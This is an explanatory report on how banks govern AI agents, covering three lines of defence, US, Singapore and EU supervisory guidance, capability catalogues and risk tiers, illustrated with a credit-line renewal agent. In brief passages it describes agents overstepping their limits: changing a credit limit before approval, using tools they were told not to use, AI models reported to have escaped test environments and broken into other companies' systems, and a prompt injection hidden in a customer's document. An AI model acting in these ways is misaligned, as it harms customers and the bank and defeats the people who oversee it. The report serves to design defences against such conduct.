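# Risk frameworks and data-access limits for AI agents in financial institutions

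## How banks control work, and what changes when an agent does it

An AI agent is a computer system built on a language model that plans several steps and carries them out by calling other software. Banks use agents, or plan to, for vetting new clients, accounting for trades, preparing credit decisions and other work with many small steps. A risk framework is the set of rules, roles and checks that a bank, insurer or asset manager uses to keep such work within the risks it has agreed to take. It includes limits on data access, which specify which records a person or program may read and what may happen to the contents afterwards. Financial institutions wrote most of these rules for employees, who work at human speed, log in under their own names and are accountable for what they do. An agent differs from an employee on each of these points, so some of the rules stop working when an agent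 takes over the steps, while others work much as before.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot open a customer's file or change a credit limit. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts that surround it. Standing instructions set out the task and the bank's rules. Tools connect the agent to databases, file systems and outside services. Memory holds documents the agent can look up and notes from earlier steps. Guardrails are the policies and checks meant to keep the whole system within bounds. The orchestration layer, an ordinary program, coordinates the model and the other parts.

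These parts work in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the task, then produces a request, such as one for the last twelve months of a customer's account. The orchestration layer passes the request to the right tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or a check stops it. Each request is a tool call, and the whole sequence, including any human approvals, is a run. Szpruch and colleagues call a run a trajectory and think risk managers should examine it first, because a finished document can look good even if the agent skipped an approval while producing it.

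A chatbot may use the same model as an agent, but it only answers, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Many financial firms first used language models in a similar role, as "copilots". *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market survey for the US non-profit FinRegLab (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), explains that copilots draft text or code and leave the final action to an employee.

Rule-based automation, such as trading programs that buy and sell within fixed limits, has acted without a person in finance for years. But a programmer writes out its steps in advance, so the same input leads to the same action and a tester can check the branches one at a time. An agent chooses its steps as it works. Language models also draw their output from probability distributions, so the same request can lead to different wording or a different order of steps each time. In *AI Agents in Financial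 Markets*, Gong (2026) sees the main change as one of scope, because older systems automated a rule or a single prediction, such as a credit score, whereas agents increasingly automate the workflow around it.

### A worked example: renewing a credit line

A small-business credit line lets a firm borrow up to an agreed limit whenever it needs cash, and the bank reviews the line once a year. In this illustrative example, whose figures are invented, an agent handles the renewal. It collects the firm's latest accounts and tax documents, reads the firm's account history and drafts a credit memo, which sets out the case for and against lending. It then obtains approval, changes the limit in the lending system and notifies the customer.

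A credit officer completes 8 renewals a day. The agent completes 400, as many as 50 officers would. It makes 40 tool calls per renewal, or 16,000 a day.

The steps carry very different risks. A poor draft does no harm if somebody catches it, but a changed limit commits the bank's money, and a letter can't be taken back once the customer has received it. The example is plausible. Evident, a research firm that tracks 50 large banks, lists end-to-end credit automation at Danske Bank among the projects banks announced in the second quarter of 2026 (*AI Use Case Trends in Banking*, 2026).

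### How a bank controls work by its staff

Most large banks divide control among three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk and is responsible for it, so the head of small-business lending answers for the renewals that officers process. Independent risk and compliance departments form the second line. They set limits and challenge the business, and their bonuses do not depend on the loans. Internal audit, the third line, examines the other two and reports to the board.

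Model risk management developed around the formulas that banks use to score borrowers and price trades. The bank keeps a list of its models, and people who did not build a model validate it before anyone relies on it and again at set intervals. Supervisors have issued guidance on model risk management since at least 2011. Between reviews, according to Szpruch and colleagues, the bank monitors averages over batches of cases, such as accuracy, stability and drift (a gradual change in the data or the results). This works well for credit scores because each case has some inputs and a single number as output.

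Bank employees get access rights based on their jobs. An officer in small-business lending can open small-business files and the lending system, but not payroll or the trading books. A manager requests the access, the technology department grants it, and someone periodically reviews the list and removes access that people no longer need. A role nearly always gives more access than the day's task requires. An officer handling 8 renewals may be able to open several thousand files, and the bank trusts the officer to leave the rest alone.

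Separation of duties means that no one may both initiate and approve the same sensitive action. The officer who writes the credit memo cannot approve the new credit limit, and in many banks a third employee enters the limit in the system. Fraud then requires at least two people, and a colleague has a chance to catch an honest mistake.

Banks check a sample of completed work because nobody rereads all of it. A quality team might compare one renewal in twenty with the lending policy, which is two files a week for an officer who completes 40. Auditors later draw their own samples. A bank can learn something from such small samples because people have fairly steady habits, and because the officer is still there to explain a file that looks odd.

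### What these controls take for granted about people

The most obvious assumption behind these controls is that people are slow. An officer who misreads the lending policy produces at most 8 faulty renewals a day, or about 170 between monthly checks. An agent with the same misreading produces 8,400 in the same time. It would take 50 officers to renew that many lines, and they would not all misread the policy in the same way, whereas the agent repeats its error in every file that triggers it.

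Sampling also becomes less effective. Checking one renewal in twenty now means reviewing 20 files a day, with 800 tool calls behind them. Szpruch and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely see those calls. They see a summary or the final document, but not the searches and intermediate steps that could have shown the problem. Averages also help little. If 99% of runs are in order, the monitoring report looks excellent, but four customers a day still get a faulty renewal.

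A bank can restore this assumption by capping the number of renewals per hour, though it then gives up much of what it wanted the agent for. A cap also does little about errors that take years to surface. *Agentic slowdown* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reports remarks by Faraz Shafiq, who leads AI products at the US bank Wells Fargo, that make this point about lending. The bank grants the credit today, and the default that shows the decision was wrong may come five years later. Loan officers' mistakes surface just as late, but an agent may by then have repeated one mistake across a large part of the loan book.

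Controls for staff also rely on each person having one identity. When the log shows that an officer's account opened a file, the bank assumes the officer opened it. But an agent may run under the officer's login, or under a technical account that several programs share, and many copies of the agent can run at once. Unless the bank deliberately sets up a way to link each action to a particular person or agent, the log will correctly show which account acted but be nearly useless for finding out who did what.

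Tacit judgement is a harder case. Lending policies can be fairly short because staff fill in the gaps. An officer who notices that a bakery's takings doubled in a month without a new shop opening will call to ask why, even if no rule requires it. A language model may well flag the bakery too, but a bank cannot count on it to use such judgement, especially about what the agent itself should leave alone. Nimish Panchmatia, chief data and transformation officer at the Singaporean bank DBS, said in the summer of 2026 that a model with access to two tools, and an instruction to use only one, will probably use both. Mousavizadeh and Ayles quote him as saying that it will "find the easiest path".

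That is an executive's observation, not a measurement, but it fits the incidents of that summer, when AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Most officers understand that access left open by mistake is not permission to use it. It is safer to assume that an agent may use anything it can reach, and banks have begun to build limits into their systems instead of relying on instructions.

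Fear of punishment helps control bank staff, but it does not work on an agent. An officer who looks up a neighbour's account risks dismissal, a ban from the industry and perhaps prosecution, and that risk deters much misconduct that no technical control would catch. A bank can switch an agent off or rewrite its instructions, but it has no reason to expect the threat of either to deter the agent as the threat of dismissal deters an officer. Punishment can still deter the people around the agent, provided that one of them is clearly accountable for what it does.

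Banks use second checks and workload limits because people tire and get careless late in the day. An agent's 400th renewal need not be any worse than its first, but Shafiq said that on long-running work, agents are "actually not that great". Wells Fargo's mortgage process has roughly 1,100 steps, which the bank would need to break into small tasks that are easy to verify. The people who check the agent's work still tire, and they now have far more to approve. Szpruch and colleagues expect cognitive overload to make it unrealistic for people to check every intermediate step consistently.

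Finally, when an employee resigns, the personnel department has their accounts closed by the last day, and a transfer to another team prompts a change of access. An agent has no resignation or transfer to prompt these changes, so when a pilot project ends and the team moves on, the agent's access stays open until somebody remembers it. An agent's behaviour can also change while its permissions stay the same, because a supplier updates the model or a colleague edits the instructions.

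Many of the same controls apply whether a human or an agent does the work. A process still needs an owner, an independent challenger and a second party for sensitive actions, and access should still fit the task. In one respect an agent is easier to control than an officer, because a bank can record all 16,000 tool calls and have a program check each one against the rules, while it can never record everything an officer looked at or had in mind. The bank has this advantage only if it has built such a record.

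### How far agents are in use

Surveys from 2026 suggest that about half of financial firms are using or piloting AI agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of these, 52% reported adopting agentic AI, including 29% that were only piloting it. Adoption was higher among technology-led newcomers (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). The firms assessed themselves, and the centre warns that its sample probably overrepresents small firms and firms already keen on AI. A June 2026 survey by the accounting firm KPMG found that 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026).

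Counts of what large banks have announced are somewhat more reliable. CIO Dive (2025) reported that nine of the 50 banks Evident tracks had documented agents in pilot or production in the first half of 2025. Mousavizadeh and Ayles found that more than half had at least one in production by August 2026. The later measure is stricter because it excludes pilots, so the growth looks real if we accept the banks' own descriptions.

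Growth has been uneven. By Evident's count, agentic tools made up 15% of the banks' new AI projects in the last quarter of 2025, 31% in the first quarter of 2026 and 17% in the second. The number of new agentic tools fell less sharply than their share, from roughly 20 to 16, because the total number of new projects jumped to 93. Mousavizadeh and Ayles attribute the slowdown largely to banks' ambition to have agents run whole processes, which takes longer to build.

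People disagree about how many of these systems are really agents. Quick and colleagues noted in 2025 that firms sometimes use the word for copilots and advice chatbots that cannot take any action, which makes real adoption hard to measure. The research firm Gartner called this practice among sellers "agent washing" and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies offering agentic AI sold genuine agents, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). That estimate covers suppliers to every industry and is now well over a year old. In October 2026, *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) still advised skepticism about claims of adoption, because there was no clear definition or way to measure the return.

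Some cases are hard to classify. Morgan Stanley planned, among other things, to test assistants that send reminders and recommendations to its financial advisers in the summer of 2026, according to PYMNTS. If the adviser carries out every recommendation by hand, the assistant is close to a copilot and the older controls are largely adequate, but they are not adequate if the assistant can place orders itself. Public announcements seldom make this clear, and they now disclose results less often. Evident found that only 27% of new projects in the second quarter of 2026 came with a disclosed outcome, down from 41% in the previous quarter.

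## What the risk framework should govern: the model, the software or the worker

A bank that wants to use the renewal agent has to decide which of its existing rulebooks applies. The model risk team could validate the agent as it would a credit-scoring model, the technology department could secure it like any other program that opens customer files, or the head of small-business lending could supervise it much as they would a junior officer. The choice matters because each group looks for different faults.

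### Three classifications, tried on the credit renewal

Suppose four things go wrong with the renewals in one month. The agent counts a loan from a bakery's owner as sales and so overstates what the bakery can repay. A customer uploads a document with hidden text, which the agent treats as an instruction to recommend a higher limit (an attack called prompt injection). The agent changes another firm's limit before the approval arrives. After a supplier updates the language model, the agent stops opening the tax documents in some files, although its memos are as well written as before.

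If the bank classifies the agent as a model, validators will run it on several hundred old files and compare its memos with those of experienced officers. They would probably find the mistake about sales. If they repeated the test after the update, they might also notice the effect of the missing tax documents. But they could miss the limit that changed too early, because they would be checking only memos, and the memo for that firm may be good.

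The official US definition of a model also fits agents awkwardly. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This covers the credit score that the agent looks up, but not a memo, a letter or a changed limit, because none of those is an estimate.

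Security staff would start with what the agent can reach. They would ask which accounts it uses, whether it can write to the lending system without an approval number, and what happens when the supplier changes something. These questions would give them a good chance of preventing the early limit change and containing the hidden text. They would find little wrong in the bakery case, because a program with valid access put a memo in the right folder and nothing crashed.

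A lending manager who supervises the agent as a worker is the person most likely to find the bakery's sales figure odd, and would insist on approval before any limit changes. However, managers normally read finished files, which may not show which documents the agent left unopened. Classifying the agent as a worker also makes the bank more likely to give it an officer's broad access rights.

No single classification catches all four faults, so the bank needs all three kinds of control. This is difficult because each department can reasonably believe that another has dealt with the remaining faults.

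### What US supervisors have decided

From 2011, large US banks managed their models under guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

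The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance in a footnote, where they call the technology "novel and rapidly evolving". They add there that a bank's general risk management and governance should guide its controls for whatever the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are still subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, likewise said she expected "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the adoption of agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

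In the credit renewal, the model guidance gives the bank detailed advice only on the credit score, the part of the process the bank already understood best. The guidance does not cover the agent that reads the score and writes the memo. Nor does it cover the simple program that enters the new limit, because the agencies also exclude software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or financial theory behind it.

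Commentators disagree about what the agencies meant. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left agents out because the technology moves too fast for any fixed framework, not necessarily because governance does not apply. Another, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers now have to sort out agentic AI by themselves.

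The agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not seem to have issued it since.

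The OCC went further on its own on 4 November 2026, when it published a framework for its bank examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI, following an executive order that autumn. The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat the technology as a separate category of risk. An agent can add to a bank's credit, compliance or operational risk, and the bank should manage the agent's contribution as part of those risks. Examiners may judge a use case by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

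The OCC's framework draws on all three classifications: model, software and worker. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists model risk principles that "may be instructive", security controls that cover an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, and human review of the agent's actions. A bank may also document what the agent should and should not do, what data it can access and when a person must step in. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but a bank that knows what its examiner will ask about has a fairly strong reason to prepare an answer.

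Federal regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October they were also asking whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own material for inspecting AI in September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes that material as a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers.

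### Singapore, Britain and the European Union

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued a single set of guidelines for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability on 7 October 2028.

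These headings match the four areas of the draft MAS issued for consultation in November 2025. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists these as oversight of AI risk, the systems and policies for managing it, controls over the AI life cycle, and the skills and capacity an institution needs. MAS wanted controls in proportion to how material the risk is, according to Fintech News Singapore. Linklaters' *Singapore* noted that the draft had a 12-month transition period, so institutions have gained an extra year for the life cycle controls. These controls are probably the harder part for agents, because they include testing and monitoring each system.

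In the meantime, institutions in Singapore can use a practical handbook that financial firms and other industry partners developed as part of a toolkit MAS announced in March 2026. The toolkit covers agents as well as older forms of AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). A Singaporean bank therefore has one framework for both the credit score and the agent that uses it, while an American bank has guidance for the score and an examiner's checklist for the agent.

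The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles for model risk management in 2023. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by use, and its high-risk uses include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, so the Act may cover a renewal for a sole trader but not one for a company. More recently, Anand and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they were concerned that advances in AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had feared.

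### Why validation before launch is not enough

Supervisors can leave the classification open, but a bank has to decide what evidence it wants before it lets the agent loose. Validation works well for a credit score. Szpruch and colleagues argue that it cannot do the same job for an agent, for reasons that fit into four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent causes harm through its actions, such as changing a limit or sending a letter, and one run can contain many of them.
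2. The actions depend on the wording of documents and the results of earlier steps, so there are far too many possible runs to test in advance.
3. Small differences in wording can lead to materially different runs, so a clean test on one file is weak evidence about a similar file.
4. A single run can fail badly while the averages look acceptable.
5. Therefore tests before launch and periodic averages cannot ensure that each run follows the rules, and the bank must also check runs while they happen.

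Simple arithmetic supports the second premise. If the agent had only three options at each of its 40 tool calls, there would be 3^40 possible runs, or about 12 billion billion. A bank can test a sample of these runs instead of all of them, because most differ in ways that do no harm.

Sampling also has limits. If 1,000 test renewals produce no serious failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3% (a standard approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean tests). At 400 renewals a day, that still allows for more than one serious failure daily. To be equally confident that serious failures average fewer than one a month, the bank would need roughly 25,000 clean tests. The test files would also have to resemble customers' actual files closely enough, and the third premise gives some reason to doubt that they will.

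The argument is sound, but it shows that testing is incomplete, not useless. A check during the run helps more with some faults than with others. A program outside the language model can refuse every limit change that lacks an approval number. The bank then has to test that program and make sure nothing can bypass it, but the number of possible runs no longer matters for this rule. A check that simple can't detect that the bakery's "sales" were a loan from its owner. For such mistakes, the bank still depends heavily on how well it tested the agent beforehand and on somebody reading the memo.

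### Extending model risk management or starting afresh

Defenders of the old life cycle can fairly reply that it never relied only on validation at launch. Besides the inventory and validation, SR 26-2 describes comparing results with real outcomes, monitoring performance as conditions change, and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get something changed. All of this makes sense for an agent. The guidance also covers some problems often presented as new, such as staff using a sound model for the wrong purpose, or a bank being unable to see the inner workings of a supplier's product.

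The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body, made this case to the White House's science office in October 2025. CBA (2025) asked for "tactical, common-sense enhancements" to existing policy and opposed a comprehensive overhaul. It wanted regulators to clarify how their model risk principles apply to AI. Six months later, the agencies said the guidance does not apply to agents. The CBA has an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, but its argument does not depend on that interest, because banks have trained staff and working committees for model risk and a replacement would take years to build.

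The reply's weak point is timing. Traditional monitoring produces a report that somebody reads after the event, and nothing in this life cycle stops an action before it happens. Szpruch and colleagues accept this and propose to extend model risk management, keeping its inventory, validation and independent challenge but adding controls that operate while the agent is running.

Others would build a separate framework. Domino, which sells software for managing AI models, reports that a panel it hosted recommended a "parallel governance framework" for generative and agentic systems. The panel wanted banks to list these systems by the complexity of their reasoning, their autonomy and their impact, whether or not each one meets the technical definition of a model. It also noted that SR 26-2 leaves some matters open, including AI inside suppliers' products and agents' orchestration layers. Domino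 would benefit if banks needed new software for this work, so its report is weak evidence of what banks in general want. But a reasonable argument for a separate framework is that validators are mostly trained in statistics, and someone who is good at testing a default model may know little about access rights or hidden instructions in a PDF.

A parallel framework would divide oversight of a single process. Suppose an agent assesses a building firm using a credit score built for shops. The score works as designed, and the agent copies it correctly into its memo. Under separate frameworks, each team could approve its own part, and neither would be responsible for the mistake. This is a good reason to follow the OCC in treating agents as a source of existing risks, and to bring security staff into the model risk process instead of creating a separate one. Which department owns the policy matters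 less than whether it can see whole runs and has the power to stop them.

### Approving capabilities instead of use cases or tools

An extended framework still has to specify what the bank approves. The underlying language model is too general, since the same model may summarise news for one team and change credit limits for another. Szpruch and colleagues also reject approving individual use cases or individual tools. If a bank validates every use case from scratch, the work grows with each new agent, and reviewers will reach inconsistent decisions about nearly identical components. If it approves individual tools, it has to repeat the validation whenever it replaces one. It also misses the context, because an email tool that is harmless for internal reminders is much riskier when it sends credit decisions to customers.

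They propose to approve capabilities. A capability is an AI component that carries out a clearly specified, bounded set of actions, and its definition has three parts:

- **Authority:** the tools and resources it may use, and how far it may use them.
- **Constraints:** the conditions that the bank must enforce, such as required approvals, forbidden sequences and time windows.
- **Evidence:** the measurements, thresholds and records that the bank needs to validate and monitor it.

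For the renewal agent, one capability might be drafting a credit memo. Its authority would be to read one firm's accounts and history and to save a draft. Its constraints might be that the agent can't send anything outside the bank and that every figure must match a source document. The evidence could be error rates on old files, the minimum score the bank will accept, and a log of the documents the agent opened. Changing the firm's credit limit would be a separate capability, with much more authority and therefore stricter conditions.

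The bank records its approved capabilities in a catalogue. Each entry has a version number and states what the capability does, what it may access, what evidence supports it and where the bank uses it. When the lending department wants an agent for equipment loans, it can reuse the catalogued memo-drafting capability along with its tests, thresholds and known weaknesses. The risk department then concentrates on what is new. If the new agent needs a capability outside the catalogue, or combines capabilities in a materially new way, the inherited approval no longer applies and the bank does a full evaluation. The bank also reassesses the risk if the new use brings more autonomy, stronger permissions, worse consequences, wider exposure or errors that are harder to reverse, the same factors that determine an agent's risk tier.

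Testing each shared capability once could save a lot of work. A bank with 30 use cases that each need six capabilities would test 180 components if it approved every use case from scratch. If all 30 drew on a catalogue of 20 capabilities, the bank would test 20 components and review 30 combinations. A failure in one agent can also become a new test for every other agent that shares the capability.

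It is uncertain how much of this a real bank would save. Szpruch and colleagues forecast that the number of distinct capabilities will grow much more slowly than the number of use cases. This seems plausible for reading documents and drafting memos, but less so for specialised work such as settling derivatives trades. A bank with only three or four agents may find it simpler to approve each use case and postpone the catalogue.

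The proposal also creates a problem with independence. The second line of defence owns the catalogue, the standards of evidence and the thresholds. The business builds and tests the capabilities, the second line reviews them, and the business builds its agents from the approved ones. But once 30 agents depend on an entry that the second line approved, its staff may find it awkward to say that the entry was never good enough. Internal audit would need to examine the catalogue as closely as it examines the agents.

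### What reuse can miss when capabilities are combined

Some risks arise only when capabilities are combined. A capability that reads tax documents is safe if it cannot send anything, and one that writes to customers is fairly safe if it has no access to confidential files. An agent with both may send a customer another firm's figures, even though each capability has stayed within its own authority.

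Small error rates also add up. If the renewal uses six capabilities that each work correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, all six work in about 94% of runs. Out of 400 renewals a day, roughly 23 would be faulty. The errors may well not be independent if all six capabilities use the same language model. Fewer runs could then be faulty, but a capability that checks the memo would tend to miss the mistakes that the drafting capability makes.

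Repeated attempts can also undermine a check. Suppose the checker wrongly passes 5% of bad memos, which the bank considers acceptable. If the agent can revise a rejected memo and submit up to ten versions, all of them bad, one will get through about 40% of the time. Testing the drafter and the checker separately would not reveal this, because the problem comes from the loop that connects them.

Szpruch and colleagues do anticipate such problems. Their programme includes testing the assembled agent under ordinary and hostile conditions before deployment. It also allows rules that cover a whole run, such as a ban on writing to any system after the agent has handled sensitive data. These measures would address the leaked tax figures and, if someone set a limit on attempts, the endless redrafting.

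It is still difficult to decide when a combination is "materially" new, because almost every new use case joins capabilities in a slightly different order or feeds them slightly different documents. A bank that treats every difference as material will run a full evaluation nearly every time and lose most of the saving, but if it dismisses most differences, it will sooner or later approve a dangerous combination based on tests that never included it. A sensible compromise would be to review most closely the combinations that join confidential data to an outside channel or let the agent retry until a check passes, and to review more lightly those where the agent can only read and draft.

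## Rating the risk of one agent and of many together

A bank cannot fully review every new agent, so it needs a way to decide which ones deserve the most scrutiny. Most proposals sort use cases into risk tiers that determine how strict the controls must be. These ratings cover one agent at a time, so they don't capture the risk that agents built on the same language model can fail together.

### Five dimensions and four tiers

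Szpruch and colleagues, who proposed the capability catalogue, judge a use case on five dimensions:

- Agency is how far the agent plans and adapts over several steps on its own.
- Authority is what the agent may do. It rises from reading and computing, through updating internal records and releasing material outside the bank, to committing the bank to a business action.
- Impact is the harm that a failure would do to the bank's finances, its customers or its standing with regulators.
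- Exposure is how often the agent runs and how open it is to outside material, such as documents that customers upload.
- Recoverability is how easily the bank can detect, contain and reverse a failure.

Authority and impact mainly determine the tier, and the other three amplify them. Suppose, using invented figures for the credit renewal, that 1% of the agent's 400 daily runs go wrong. If the agent can only save a draft, and correcting a bad one takes $20 of an officer's time, the four errors cost $80 a day. If the agent can change the credit limit and an error costs $5,000 on average, they cost $20,000 a day. Doubling the number of runs doubles both totals, so exposure matters, but authority and impact determine how much each error costs.

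Szpruch and colleagues treat exposure as a property of the use case, so a bank cannot claim lower exposure because it has added a checkpoint. Otherwise, the bank could use strict controls to justify a lower tier, then use the lower tier to justify weaker controls. The bank can claim lower exposure if it removes a permission, because the agent can then do less.

| Tier | Typical uses | Main controls |
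|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Summaries, internal search, drafting support | Read-only data access; no outside actions; human review before any consequential step; logs of prompts, outputs and sources |
| 2. Bounded workflow | Internal automation, document processing, controlled decision support | A list of approved tools with minimum permissions; approval before the agent writes or sends anything; tests of each capability, including hostile ones; a record of tool use |
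| 3. High impact | Credit decision support, compliance work, external communications | Formal scoring of likelihood and severity; program code that defines the permitted sequences of steps; authorisation at every step; monitoring for near misses and gradual changes in behaviour; runs that investigators can replay |
| 4. Critical autonomous | Autonomous transactions, external commitments | No permissions except those explicitly granted; separate parties to approve and execute; an immediate stop on any violation; isolated systems; mandatory means of rollback or containment |

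Each tier keeps the aims of the one below it but requires stronger safeguards. In Tier 1, the main safeguard is a person who reads the output. From Tier 3 upwards, Szpruch and colleagues say the bank should not rely mainly on human review at the moment of action, and in Tier 4 they assume that people will rarely have time to step in.

The framework has no scores, weights or cut-off points, so two careful reviewers could put the same agent in different tiers. Model risk executives from several large banks commented on drafts, but the paper illustrates the tiers with hypothetical cases and doesn't report any trial of the framework.

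### Rating the credit renewal twice

The table below compares an agent that only drafts the credit memo with one that also changes the limit after an officer approves.

| Dimension | Drafts the memo | Also changes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Moderate: it chooses which documents to open and in what order | Slightly higher |
| Authority | Read, compute, save a draft | Commit the bank to lend |
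| Impact | Wasted time, or a bad loan if the officer relies on a bad memo | A bad loan, or a sound firm without credit |
| Exposure | 400 runs a day on documents from customers | The same |
| Recoverability | The officer can discard the draft | The bank can restore the limit, but the firm may already have drawn the money |

Tier 2 seems right for the drafting agent if officers check its memos, because it takes too many steps on its own for Tier 1 but its mistakes are easy to discard. Szpruch and colleagues list drafting support under Tier 1 and credit decision support under Tier 3, and a credit memo can be either, depending on how heavily the officers rely on it. Ten officers who share 400 memos in an eight-hour day have 12 minutes for each, which is enough to check the main figures. Two officers have less than two and a half minutes and will mostly approve whatever the memo recommends. The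 agent is then shaping credit decisions, and a rating below Tier 3 would be hard to defend.

Permission to change the limit moves the agent to Tier 3, however many officers there are. The agent now has more authority, which makes impact and recoverability worse. A bank that watched only the language model, the documents and the number of runs would miss this change, because all three stay the same. If the agent could change limits without anyone's approval, it would belong in Tier 4.

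A new use case can inherit the approval of the capabilities it reuses only if it is no worse than approved uses on any of the same five dimensions. Szpruch and colleagues call a deterioration on any dimension incremental residual risk. The memo-drafting agent for equipment loans might show none and keep its inherited approval. The agent that changes limits loses it because it has greater authority. Its memos are better tested, but an improvement on one dimension can't offset a deterioration on another.

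Before approving the new use, the bank also asks whether it needs stronger checks than earlier uses did, and whether the bank can record enough of each run to enforce the rules and reconstruct an incident.

An agent's risk can rise on one dimension without moving it to a higher tier. Going from 400 runs a day to 480 increases exposure, but the bank might only tighten a threshold. Five increases of 20%, however, would bring the agent to almost 1,000 runs a day, and each would look modest if the bank compared it only with the last approved level. Comparing each change with the last full evaluation would be safer.

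### Two other ways to describe an agent's risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula banks use to calculate expected losses on loans, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the money the bank would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, replace these factors with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius". They then sort agents into tiers by the related properties of autonomy, reversibility and blast radius.

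Autonomy is the number of steps between human checks. If each step has a probability h of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. If h is 0.1%, that probability is about 1% for 10 steps and 3.9% for the renewal's 40 steps. Reversibility is the chance of detecting a harmful action in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing the damage. If those chances are 80% and 50%, the bank can expect to undo 40% of the harm.

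An action's blast radius is the records, accounts, systems or dollars it can reach, including through dormant permissions that an attacker might activate. At 400 renewals a day, the bank in the example has about 100,000 credit lines. If the average limit is $50,000 and the agent's account can change any of them, its blast radius is $5 billion. An agent whose account can change only the line under review has a blast radius of $50,000. The five-dimension rating could easily miss this difference, because both agents have the authority to commit the bank.

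Nagaraj and Lee also give a good reason not to estimate the factors separately and multiply their averages. A successful attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from the bank and open up more systems at the same time. In their simulation, multiplying the averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per customer session, but the true figure is $1,775. They chose the simulation's parameters for illustration and did not calibrate them to real agents. They also set no boundaries between tiers.

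Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that neither detection nor reversibility can make irreversible harm acceptable, so the bank must make the action that causes it impossible. Their proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the action. An officer who must approve a change to a limit before it takes effect sometimes can, and they accept that other controls can then partly replace prevention.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard description of each deployed agent instead of a score. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and Szpruch is among the co-authors, so the two proposals are not fully independent. An Agent Reliability Profile is a claim that an agent works reliably within a boundary, and the boundary has four parts:

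- The autonomy tier runs from T0, where a person does the actual task, to T4, where the agent acts without approval at the time. At T2 a person approves every material action, and at T3 the agent handles the task and asks for help when it is uncertain.
- The operational design domain is the setting the agent is meant for, including the business process, data, customers and country.
- The action classes are the kinds of action that the bank permits or prohibits. There are twelve, from reading a record to creating other agents.
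- The control envelope is the set of safeguards around the agent.

Six further entries cover details such as the sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected. The Profile also rates the quality of the evidence. At Level 1 the bank describes its agent from its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest of the four parts' levels, so strong evidence about permitted actions cannot make up for an untested control.

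For the renewal, the agent could stay at autonomy tier T2 even if it changes limits, provided that an officer really considers each change. If the approval log shows that officers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3 regardless of its settings. But letting the agent change limits extends its permitted actions beyond reading, analysing and drafting to include a commitment that is hard to reverse. Adding a more consequential class of action ordinarily voids the Profile, and a bank that rated agents only by autonomy would miss the change.

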